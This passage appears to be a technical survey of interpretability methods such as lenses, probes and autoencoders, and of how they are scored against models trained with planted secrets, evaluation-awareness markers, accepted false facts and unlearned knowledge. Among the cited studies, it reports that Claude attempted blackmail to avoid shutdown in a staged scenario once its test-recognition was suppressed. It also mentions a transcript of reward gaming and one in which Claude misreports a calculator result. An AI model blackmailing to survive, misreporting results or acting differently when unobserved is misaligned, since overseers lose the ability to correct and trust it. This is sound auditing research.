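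The results so far support a stage in which concepts are largely shared between languages, but they don't show whether that stage is English in any stronger sense. One test would be to remove the difference between the English and French directions from the middle layers while a model writes French. If the model depends on an English stage, its French should get worse. Another would be to use LatentLens instead of the output matrix on ordinary text, as Krojer and colleagues suggest, to see at which layers the activations of non-English words are closest to those of English words.

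## Scoring the readings against models with planted answers

Nobody knows for certain what Llama represents just before it writes "lac", so it is hard to say whether a readout of that stage is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known hidden fact or habit. They then apply each method as if they didn't know the answer, and count how often the method finds it.

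Even a high count should be compared with a text-only baseline, a guesser who sees the model's output but not its activations, because a model that acts on a secret often reveals it in what it writes. Another useful control is to apply the same method to the original model, which has no secret. If the answer shows up there too, it came from something other than the secret, such as the wording of the prompt.

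### Twenty models with a secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues introduced the Taboo game used in several tests of verbalisers. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B on conversations in which the model gives hints about a common noun, such as "smile", and the user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The noun never appears in the training data or the prompt, so each model has to infer its secret word from the hints it learns to give.

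Each model then answered ten prompts, and the methods had to guess the word from each answer:

- *Logit lens*: average each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole answer, leave out the words the model wrote, and take the highest.
- *Sparse autoencoder*: take the feature with the highest average activation at the same layer and translate it into a token.
- *Another model*: Gemma 3 12B reads the hints and guesses.
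- *Token forcing*: write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and let the model continue.

The last two use only text. Token forcing and direct prompting used their own prompts instead of the shared ten.

| Method | Right at least once in ten | Most common guess right | All guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
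| Token forcing, no game first | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| Token forcing, after three turns of the game | 70% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Another model | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 10% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 20% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 10% | 35% |

The model that only read the hints found the word for 19 of the 20 secret-keepers, and the logit lens found it for seven. With five guesses per answer, the logit lens found 15, but that allows up to 50 guesses per model, compared with the reader's ten. Cywiński and colleagues play down the reader's success because a model that conceals an objective is unlikely to give hints about it. That is a fair point, but if the hints give the word away, the game can't show that anyone needs the lens. The choice of layer 32 probably also raises the scores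 of the lens and the autoencoder a little, since the researchers picked it because the secret words often appeared there.

### Secrets that are harder to guess

In October 2025 the group followed up with a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). It kept Taboo, with the words "gold", "moon" and "flag", and added two other kinds of secret. One model, made from Llama 3.3 70B, obeys instructions written in Base64 (an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits) but refuses to decode them. Another gives advice that assumes the user is a woman, or in a second version a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

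A smaller language model acts as the auditor. It reads one prompt and one response, with or without a method's output, and guesses the secret. The researchers tell it what kind of secret to look for.

The study also improves the way it selects features. In the earlier Taboo test, features that are active on almost any text could crowd out the informative ones. The new score for a feature f is

score(f) = (average activation of f) × log(1/d_f)

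where d_f is the fraction of ordinary tokens on which f is active. A feature active on one token in a thousand has its activation multiplied by 6.9, and one active on half of all tokens by only 0.7.

On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and the autoencoder made the auditor more successful in most settings. The same methods applied to the original models didn't help, and sometimes misled the auditor. The exception was the Base64 secret, because Llama can partly decode Base64 without extra training. The comparison with the original models is the best evidence in the study that the methods detect the planted secret rather than just supplying the auditor with plausible words.

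When the prompt asked directly for the secret, the most effective methods were again text-only. Writing the start of the model's reply, or getting the model to write the user's next message, revealed the Base64 instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and the autoencoder helped less, and no method worked well on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may be absent from the activations during the refusal. If so, an auditor who reads activations only during refusals could miss a secret that is easy to detect when the model is doing something else.

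The auditor sees only one exchange, so the text-only baseline is weaker than it would be in a real audit. The researchers acknowledge that a person who talked to the model for longer might uncover the secret without any special method.

In an earlier draft of the study, the Taboo and gender models were trained only on material connected with their secrets. This biased their activations towards the secret and made the activation-based methods "unrealistically effective" on Taboo. To correct this, the final version adds ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

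### A sign for suspected tests

A Taboo model has the same secret in every conversation, but whether a model suspects it is being tested can change from prompt to prompt. A method for detecting that suspicion therefore needs an answer key for each prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to provide one.

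They first trained it on roughly 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the sign in its written reasoning. During the experiments, a system prompt identified the model as a member of this family.

How often the sign appears does depend on what the model is told about its situation. With a statement added to the system prompt that this was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in under 1% of answers on every benchmark tried. With a statement that this was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5% to 94%.

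Without either statement, the sign mostly follows the format of the question. It appeared in almost all answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Across prompts, it had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test question, and −0.09 with its remarks that the user was trying to evaluate it. The sign is therefore a reasonable indicator that a prompt looks like an exam, but a poor indicator that the model suspects someone is checking whether it will misbehave, which matters more in a safety test.

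Donnelly and colleagues scored the methods by AUC, which here measures how often an answer with the sign scores higher than one without it. If two answers with the sign score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the answer with the sign scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A value well below 0.5 means that answers with the sign tend to score lower than those without it.

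All the methods were built on the original Qwen, so their construction used no information about what the sign meant. The table shows results from the position just before the model starts to reason, where each method did best overall. The two Jacobian lens columns use the same lens with different word lists. WildChat contains real users' conversations, BBH contains reasoning puzzles, and the other two datasets contain requests with added hints of a test.

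| Benchmark | Best probe | Jacobian lens, published list | Jacobian lens, extended lists | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The median for the lens rises from 0.531 to 0.717 with a different choice of words. The evaluation words explain only part of the gap, because the first readout subtracts the score of unrelated control words, while the second subtracts the score of words about real deployment. The second is also the best of 22 readouts, chosen by its results on these same benchmarks. Someone auditing an ordinary model has no such results to choose by, so 0.531, from a list fixed in advance, is probably closer to what they should expect. The probe and oracle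 columns benefit from the same kind of selection, out of ten probes and 18 ways of questioning the oracle.

BBH shows why a text-only baseline matters. All its prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, better than anything in the table. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.519 and 0.657 for the lens, and 0.562 for the oracle.

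The oracle's result looks even weaker when compared with a control. With the oracle training switched off, the same model scored a median of 0.362 on the same question. Reversing those answers would give 0.638, slightly more than the trained oracle's 0.632. The training may therefore have taught the model which way round to answer without helping it extract any more information from the activation.

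Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, even though the cues are conspicuous and the model marks its own answers with a sign. This seems right, although the methods may test for something slightly different from what the sign records.

### Words for "false" in a model that repeats falsehoods

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) planted beliefs instead of secrets. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to accept any statement inside a special tag in its prompt, for example that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. The trained model reasons from such statements and invents supporting detail, but it could do this without believing them.

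To look for signs of disbelief, they used a Jacobian lens and counted how many of the top ten tokens were words such as "wrong", "mistaken" and "bogus", from a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms. These are the average counts per layer, over layers 16 to 28, at the point where the model has just read the whole statement:

| Model | Statement in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
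| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model's results show that the count can distinguish false statements from true ones, so a count near zero on a false statement is informative in the other results. Sutradhar and Roger also ruled out the possibility that training had simply moved the model's coordinates away from the lens. When they fitted a new lens to each trained model, the gap between true and false statements in the tag was still at most 0.004.

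They take this to suggest that the model doesn't treat the tagged statement as false. Another of their results makes it less clear that the model believes the statement. On a separate set of false statements, the trained models' count was 0.31 to 0.34 when the statement appeared in the system prompt without the tag, and at most 0.01 when it appeared inside the tag. Training may have taught the models to believe what the tag contains, or only to stop checking it.

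The count is also a weak guide to how firmly the model holds each falsehood. When a user objected twice, the model stood by the false statement in 47% of conversations, and the count didn't predict which statements it would keep (a rank correlation of 0.03). There isn't much variation to correlate when nearly all counts are close to zero. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the model stood by the false statement in 55% of conversations, and it tended to abandon statements with higher counts more often (−0.37).

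### When the answer key comes from another method

In all these studies, the researchers had planted something themselves, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a test with a different kind of answer key. An automated auditor, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, was given six transcripts and judged eighteen claims about what Claude was representing at the time. It could query one interpretability method at any position. A judge scored each answer out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the evidence.

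The auditor did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with natural language autoencoders on four transcripts. It did much worse with the lens on the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 on a transcript about gaming a reward and 6.0 against 9.9 on one where Claude answers an English message in Russian. The lens did modestly better than a sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one.

But the correct answers came from an earlier analysis that used the natural language autoencoders, whose output is known to include made-up details. One claim about the Russian transcript is that Claude represents the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka", the first cultural hint. The lens showed no specifically Russian tokens there, so the auditor rejected the claim and lost points. Either the auditor or the autoencoder may have been wrong. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their answer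 key could be unreliable.

The comparison also lacks an auditor that reads only the transcript. In one case Claude's calculator returns 492 and Claude reports 491, and in another Claude repeatedly works out 24 while writing 48. A careful reader could partly check these claims from the transcript alone.

The same paper tests a score for evaluation awareness, the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. The score separated positions that an autoencoder-based method had flagged from unflagged ones with an AUC of 0.853. Donnelly and colleagues took the evaluation words for their published-list readout from this paper and got 0.531 against their planted sign. The second result doesn't refute the first, because the two studies used different models and "fictional" suits a staged blackmail scenario better than a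 multiple-choice exam. Still, a score that agrees well with another method may do little better than chance against a planted answer.

Even 0.853 would produce many false alarms here, because the autoencoder method flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the 198 also catches about 6,500 of the unflagged ones.

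### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens after each step of a model's written reasoning. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer's token had a probability above 0.3. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, this matched whether the answer had already appeared in the text on only 61.9% of steps. They use this limited agreement to argue that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing as if still working it out.

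The paper checked the logit lens against two other methods. The tuned lens agreed with it on at least 99.2% of steps, and Patchscopes on about 75%. In nearly all of the disagreements with Patchscopes, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't, so the paper describes the logit lens as conservative.

The 99.2% agreement is less impressive because the tuned lens is the logit lens with a trained map added, so the two are likely to agree often. Agreement can also be high by chance if both methods nearly always give a negative result. Two unrelated detectors that each give a positive result on a random 5% of steps agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them.

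The disagreement with Patchscopes is more informative but hard to interpret. The logit lens may miss answers the model has already computed, or Patchscopes may compute the answer during its second run. The study counts a step as a mismatch if the text has stated the answer but the lens doesn't show it, so some of the 38% of mismatches could be misses by the lens rather than reasoning written after the fact.

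A second method adds less evidence if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested on 5% of prompts, and a method reports suspicion on 80% of those prompts and 10% of the rest. A single report raises the probability that the model suspects a test from 5% to 30%. A second report, from an equally good method whose errors are independent, raises it to 77%. If the second method always makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 30%.

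The lenses in these comparisons share the output matrix, so a bias in it would affect all of them. A verbaliser doesn't read activations through that matrix, but it can recover the prompt from them. If the prompt looks like a test, that might also put "fictional" at the top of a lens, so the two methods could agree just because both reflect the prompt. Changing the activations by a known amount gives a better check than comparing related methods. Gurnee and colleagues did this too, using the transcripts from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering experiment, and their word score rose and fell as it should.

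### From planted secrets to untouched models

Testing on a planted secret can show that a method is able to find something, and how it compares with reading the text. It is less useful for estimating how often the method would succeed on a model without a planted secret. The models here learned their secrets through comparatively short fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a habit learned over months of ordinary training may be more spread out. Such a habit also may not fit into one token, and the auditor won't know in advance whether to look for a word, an instruction or a gender.

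Failures generalise somewhat better than successes. If a method can't detect that a model has recognised an exam question, there is little reason to trust it to detect subtler suspicions. But a failure may also be specific to the model organism, for example if training changed the representation the method was built to read.

The Taboo scores also don't measure false alarms, because every model tested has a secret and every method has to guess. An ordinary model may have no secret to find. Measuring the false alarm rate would require adding ordinary models to the test and allowing "no secret" as an answer.

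An auditor could also take a copy of the model under examination and plant a secret as similar as possible to the one they suspect, mixing in plenty of unrelated training data. If the lens doesn't reveal the planted secret, finding nothing in the original is not much reassurance.

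## Whether the model uses what the readout shows

Finding a planted word in a readout shows that the word is decodable, but the model may not rely on it. Researchers met the same problem some years earlier when they used probes (small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations) to look for grammar in language models. The probes were very accurate, but further experiments showed that this accuracy was weak evidence that the models used the grammatical information.

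### When a probe learns the task itself

A probe that names a word's part of speech may read it from the activation, or it may just have learned which words are nouns. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, the number of part-of-speech tags. "Dog" might get label 17 in every sentence. The language model can't have learned anything about these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. These are results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

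| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes appear equally good at labelling parts of speech, but the largest does nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also affects comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may just reflect that words are easier to identify there.

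*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same random label, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. High selectivity may therefore show only that a probe is bad at memorising.

Even a perfectly selective probe wouldn't show that the model uses the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) built datasets in which a property never varies. If every sentence is in the past tense, for instance, knowing the tense can't help with the task. Models trained on such data still encoded the property.

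### Deleting a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They deleted a property from the final activations of BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. The deletion works by repetition:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions it relies on from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and continue until none does more than one point better than always guessing the commonest label.

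Removing many directions does damage regardless of what they represent, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% | 12% | 7% |
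| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 90% | 56% | 12% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92% | 90% | 62% |
| Type of name | 133 | 94% | 93% | 83% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83% | 94% | 94% |

Probes found phrase boundaries easily (guessing would be right about 59% of the time), but deleting that information did not hurt the model's performance. Broad part of speech is the clearest case of information the model uses. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because deleting them left only 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct relations and retrained the output step, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the deletion had evidently removed other information too.

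In these tests, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When those words were hidden, as in its training, deleting grammatical relations gave the same accuracy as deleting random directions, 4.67%, so that experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than deleting random directions did.

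Deleting information from a layer also tests only whether later layers use it. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and not used them again. And the procedure removes only the information that a linear classifier can find.

### Deletion, steering and swapping with a lens

A lens supplies a direction for each token, so no classifier is needed. If v is the vector for "France", deletion removes the activation's component along it, and steering adds more of it:

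delete: h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

steer: h′ = h + αv

A swap replaces one word, the source s, with another, the target t. Put their vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t]. Then

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, and c contains the amounts of the two vectors that together best account for h. Inner products would not do here, because the vectors for "France" and "China" overlap and each would pick up some of the other. The function σ exchanges the two amounts. Multiplied out, the edit is

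h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

so a swap is steering along the difference between two vectors, by an amount that depends on the activation. Anything the two vectors share cancels. If neither word is present, almost nothing happens.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses these edits to compare the three lenses on prompts with a known, unspoken intermediate word. On two-step factual questions, deleting the J-lens vector for that word changed Claude's output distribution about twice as much as deleting the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector, measured by KL divergence. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors in all three sizes of Claude. On 50 two-step questions, the J-lens swap made the new answer the most probable in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

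The J-lens should have some advantage, since its vector for a word is defined as the direction that most increases that word's score on average. But these tests measure the effect on the answer, while the vector is chosen to raise the score of the intermediate word. The test results and its recovery scores make the J-lens the best supported of the three methods for intermediate steps in Claude.

### From champagne to Paris

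Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to 6. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

Other explanations are easier to see with countries. Suppose the prompt is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the lens shows "France", and swapping "France" for "China" changes "Paris" to "Beijing". This could happen without any second step. Suppose each word's vector is a sum of simple parts:

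| | French | Chinese | Country | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beijing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Champagne" supplies the French part and "capital city" supplies the capital part, in parallel. The activation is then (1, 0, 0, 1), which is already "Paris", although the model never identified a country. "France" still scores 1 and "China" scores 0. The swap formula gives c = (2/3, −1/3), so the edit adds one copy of "China" minus "France", or (−1, 1, 0, 0). The result is (0, 1, 0, 1), which is "Beijing".

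A simpler version of the objection is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar (their cosine similarity is 0.5 here), so swapping the country also partly swaps the answer.

If either account is right, swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" directly should work at least as early in the model as swapping the countries. Gurnee and colleagues tried both kinds of swap at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word, here the country, took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. At those depths the model's answer depends on the intermediate word, and changing the answer's own vector has much less effect. This is good evidence that the model answers in two steps, though the median covers only successful trials. When an outside reviewer's group repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so models may answer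 some of these questions in one step.

Arithmetic gives stronger evidence. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49. The researchers checked this order without the lens by averaging activations over many prompts where the first sum was 21, doing the same for prompts with another first sum, and adding the difference between the two averages to one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around layer 71 on the 0–100 scale, changing the 42 did so around layer 79, and changing the 49 did so only in the last few layers.

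In Sonnet 4.5, swapping 42 for 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more probable. Swapping 21 for 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) more probable. The parallel account can't easily explain why the same number leads to different answers depending on which step it replaces.

A swap may not show which representation the model uses. Northeastern University's course notes point out that the English words in multilingual models' middle layers could be by-products that play no part in the computation. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and swapped the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer". The answer changed from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long", so the direction evidently matters. But if each vector is a concept plus an English part, the English part cancels in v_t − v_s, so the swap changes only the concept and doesn't test whether the model uses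 the English part.

### What can go wrong with an edit

Steering along a J-lens vector may change behaviour only by changing which words the model says. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who is about to shut it down. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs with attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that the model had been holding back because it recognised the test. But the model's written reasoning influences what it does next, so preventing it from writing "this is a test" might have the same effect. A useful control would block those words in the output and leave the activations alone.

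This objection is weaker when the edit changes a word other than the one edited. When Claude planned to end a line of verse with "fight", replacing "fight" with "light" changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning". When the researchers added the vector for "lightning" while Claude read a question about implanted thoughts, Claude did not name lightning until its reply reached the point of reporting an implanted thought.

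Edits are also imprecise because a lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. Suppose the true direction is u, and the lens gives v = 0.8u + 0.6e, where e is an unrelated direction and all three have length one. Deleting v from an activation that equals u leaves 0.36u − 0.48e. More than a third of the concept remains, and the edit has introduced a larger amount of e. Doubling the strength of the edit can compensate for the incomplete deletion, but it adds twice as much of e.

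Failed swaps are therefore hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in sixteen kinds of question. Of 192 swaps, 76 gave the right new answer, and doubling the strength raised that to 101. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries and none of 48 for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word's vector was only weakly active. Claude may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for "two" and "three".

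An edit can even produce exactly the right output by a route the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023, and a network with three internal numbers is enough to show it. For an input x, let

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first number follows the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so the input normally affects the output only through the third. If the input is 2 and we replace the activation's component along (1, 1, 0) with the one it would have for the input 6, the activation changes from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2) and the output changes from 2 to 6, just as if the input had changed. The edit leaves the third number, h₃, unchanged, even though it appears to have found where the network stores x.

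Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also rules out explanations most people would accept. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply is somewhat reassuring about lens vectors, because nobody trains those to change the answer to a particular question.

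But the J-lens has a related weakness. The Jacobian of this network is (0, 2, 1), because it measures how the output *would* respond to each number, whether or not that number ever varies. If we steer by α along this vector, the output rises by 5α, and 4α of that comes through h₂, which is always zero in natural activations. Adding the difference between two natural activations avoids the problem here, because that difference has no h₂ component. The arithmetic experiment that used average activations is therefore a valuable check on the swaps.

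### Splitting a concept into two parts

In the J-space experiments, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the verbalisable part of a concept is the part that matters. They recorded Claude's activation just before it replied to a prompt of the form "Tell me about [concept]", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then wrote the resulting vector as a sum of 16 J-lens vectors plus a remainder. The sum, which is the part inside the J-space, accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

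The researchers swapped each part separately while Claude thought of an item, such as a sport, and named it. In a second experiment with 90 two-step questions, they did the same for the intermediate word. They used 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of the variance.

| What they swapped | New item among the top five words | New answer to a two-step question is the top word |
|---|---|---|
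| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The method itself may account for much of the contrast between 59% and 5%. In the three-number network, the natural difference between two inputs points along (1, 0, 1). Splitting this along the Jacobian gives (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a remainder of (1, −0.4, 0.8). The first part has 10% of the variance and all of the effect on the output. The remainder has no effect, although it contains most of the difference in h₃, the only number the network uses. Similarly, removing a word's J-lens vector from a concept removes, on average, whatever makes the model say that word, and the naming experiment measures whether the model says it.

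The researchers also rescaled all the edits in the naming experiment to the same size. Because one part has 6.5% of the variance and the other has 93.5%, this strengthens the smaller part nearly fourfold relative to the larger. The 0% in the last row is also unsurprising, because if the vector for "rugby" can't change at any layer, hardly any way is left to make the model say "rugby".

The two-step questions are a better test, because the output is not the word whose vector the researchers split. On these questions, the part inside the J-space works as well as the full J-lens vectors. The remainder works in 28% of trials, but mostly stops working when the researchers hold the intermediate word's J-space amounts fixed. Later layers apparently turn the remainder back into the verbalisable form before using it. This supports the claim that Claude's reasoning on such questions passes through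 the J-space.

### What the rest of the activation does

Some of what lies outside the J-space affects the output, although *J-Space* cautions that its large share of the variance is not necessarily a large share of the information. When Claude continues a text with lines of roughly equal length, it breaks its own lines at about the right column, so it must keep track of the length. Yet no numbers appear in the J-lens readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties doesn't move the line break. When Claude is asked how long the line is, numbers do appear. It answers 46, and the same swap changes this to 65. Asked only for the first letter of the number, it answers F, or S after the swap. The pattern held across eleven passages.

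The readout can also miss grammatical information. A past-tense sentence raised a tense probe's output by about six standard deviations, even after the researchers removed the probe's J-space component, yet the word "past" remained far down the J-lens's list. In the arithmetic example, swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, which suggests that Claude does the first addition outside the J-space and only then writes 21 into it.

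A broader deletion suggests which tasks depend on the J-lens vectors. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active vectors, except those for words that Claude was likely to say next. The heaviest version of this deletion reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text. Claude's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

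A word can also appear in the readout without playing a part in the task. "Spanish" appears both when Claude continues a Spanish passage and when it names an author who writes in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude goes on writing in Spanish. But the swap covered only the question, so Claude could still have taken the language from its unedited activations on the passage. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that continuing the text depends on J-space content somewhere.

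A readout can thus be blank even while the model is using the information. Asking a question that requires the information, as in the line-length experiment, can make it appear in the readout. This shows that the model was able to produce it, but the question may have prompted a computation that would not otherwise have happened. In the line-length case, the well-placed line breaks show that Claude was already tracking line length.

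## Testing whether knowledge has been removed

Developers sometimes want to remove something a model has learned, such as a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. The surest way is to train a new model without that material, but this costs too much for large models. Unlearning is cheaper. It trains the existing model further in a way meant to remove the material (the forget set) and keep everything else (the retain set).

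After unlearning, a model usually stops giving correct answers about the material it was trained to forget, either because it has lost the knowledge or because it still has the knowledge but no longer outputs it. Layer readings may help distinguish the two. Researchers can put the same questions to the model before and after unlearning and compare what a lens, probe or map shows at each layer. This comparison is much better at showing that unlearning has failed than that it has worked.

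### Why a blank proves less than a hit

Unlearning has not removed an answer if a method can still read it from the unlearned model's middle layers and the same method does worse on a model that never learned the material. Without that difference, the answer could come from a lucky guess, a verbaliser's own knowledge, or a probe that has learned the task itself.

A blank readout may mean only that the answer is stored in a different format. In the toy model from the logit lens section, the activation (2, 1) stood for "red" and "Mars". If we add two coordinates that no row of the output matrix uses, the activation becomes (2, 1, 0, 0). If unlearning then changes it to (0, 0, 2, 1), every token has a score of zero, and the logit lens can't distinguish "red" from "Mars". The cosine similarity between the old and new activations is also zero, and on a map the point would have moved a long way.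 But the new activation still contains both numbers, and a probe trained on the new activations could recover them exactly.

The example also suggests why a little retraining can undo unlearning. A single matrix that moves the coordinates back restores every fact at once, so the model may need only a few examples to learn that matrix, and those examples may not have to include the forgotten facts. A relearning test checks for this by briefly retraining the unlearned model and measuring how much knowledge returns.

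Unlearning can also make a layer's activation the same for every question whose answer the model was trained to forget. No probe could then find the answers at that layer, because nothing there distinguishes one question from another. But the weights that produced the answers may remain in other layers, so a relearning test can reveal knowledge that both a lens and a probe miss, just as a probe can find answers that a lens misses.

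### Invented authors in five languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They translated it from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and then trained the models to say they didn't know the answers to questions about two of the authors. The score on English questions about those two fell from 93 out of 100 to about 3 in the version of Qwen that learned and unlearned in English.

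The researchers compared each question's activations before and after unlearning to find which layers had changed. The cosine similarity stayed high through the early and middle layers and dropped in the later ones. They take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses the answer near the output and leaves the knowledge in place.

The similarity scores are weak evidence for this. Even unrelated questions have a high cosine similarity in these models, and a fact may account for so little of an activation that its loss wouldn't show. Differences also tend to grow with depth whenever training changes every layer a little, because each layer works on the altered output of earlier ones. Xiang and colleagues themselves caution that similarity does not measure whether a model retrieves a fact.

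Their PCA maps have a different problem. The researchers compare the unlearned model's activations with those from before it learned about any of the authors, and count the difference as further evidence that the knowledge remains. But a model that had forgotten two authors would still know the other 198, so its activations should differ anyway. A better comparison would be a model that had only ever learned about the 198.

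The study's best evidence that the knowledge remained comes from an intervention. The researchers made a second unlearned model that had forgotten different authors, and measured the average shift that unlearning caused in its activations. When they subtracted that shift from the activations of the first unlearned model, Qwen regained about half of its lost performance on the forgotten English questions, and Gemma about 90%. The shift came from unlearning other authors, so it can't have supplied the answers. Random directions of the same size had a much smaller effect. The researchers tuned the strength of the edit on the forgotten questions, so these figures are best cases, but they still show that the models had kept answers they appeared to have forgotten.

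The same study shows that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Before any unlearning, the Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored only 11 on German questions. Telling it to reply in English raised the score by 61 points. The model could evidently retrieve the facts when questioned in German, but couldn't express them in German.

### Telling which questions the model should have forgotten

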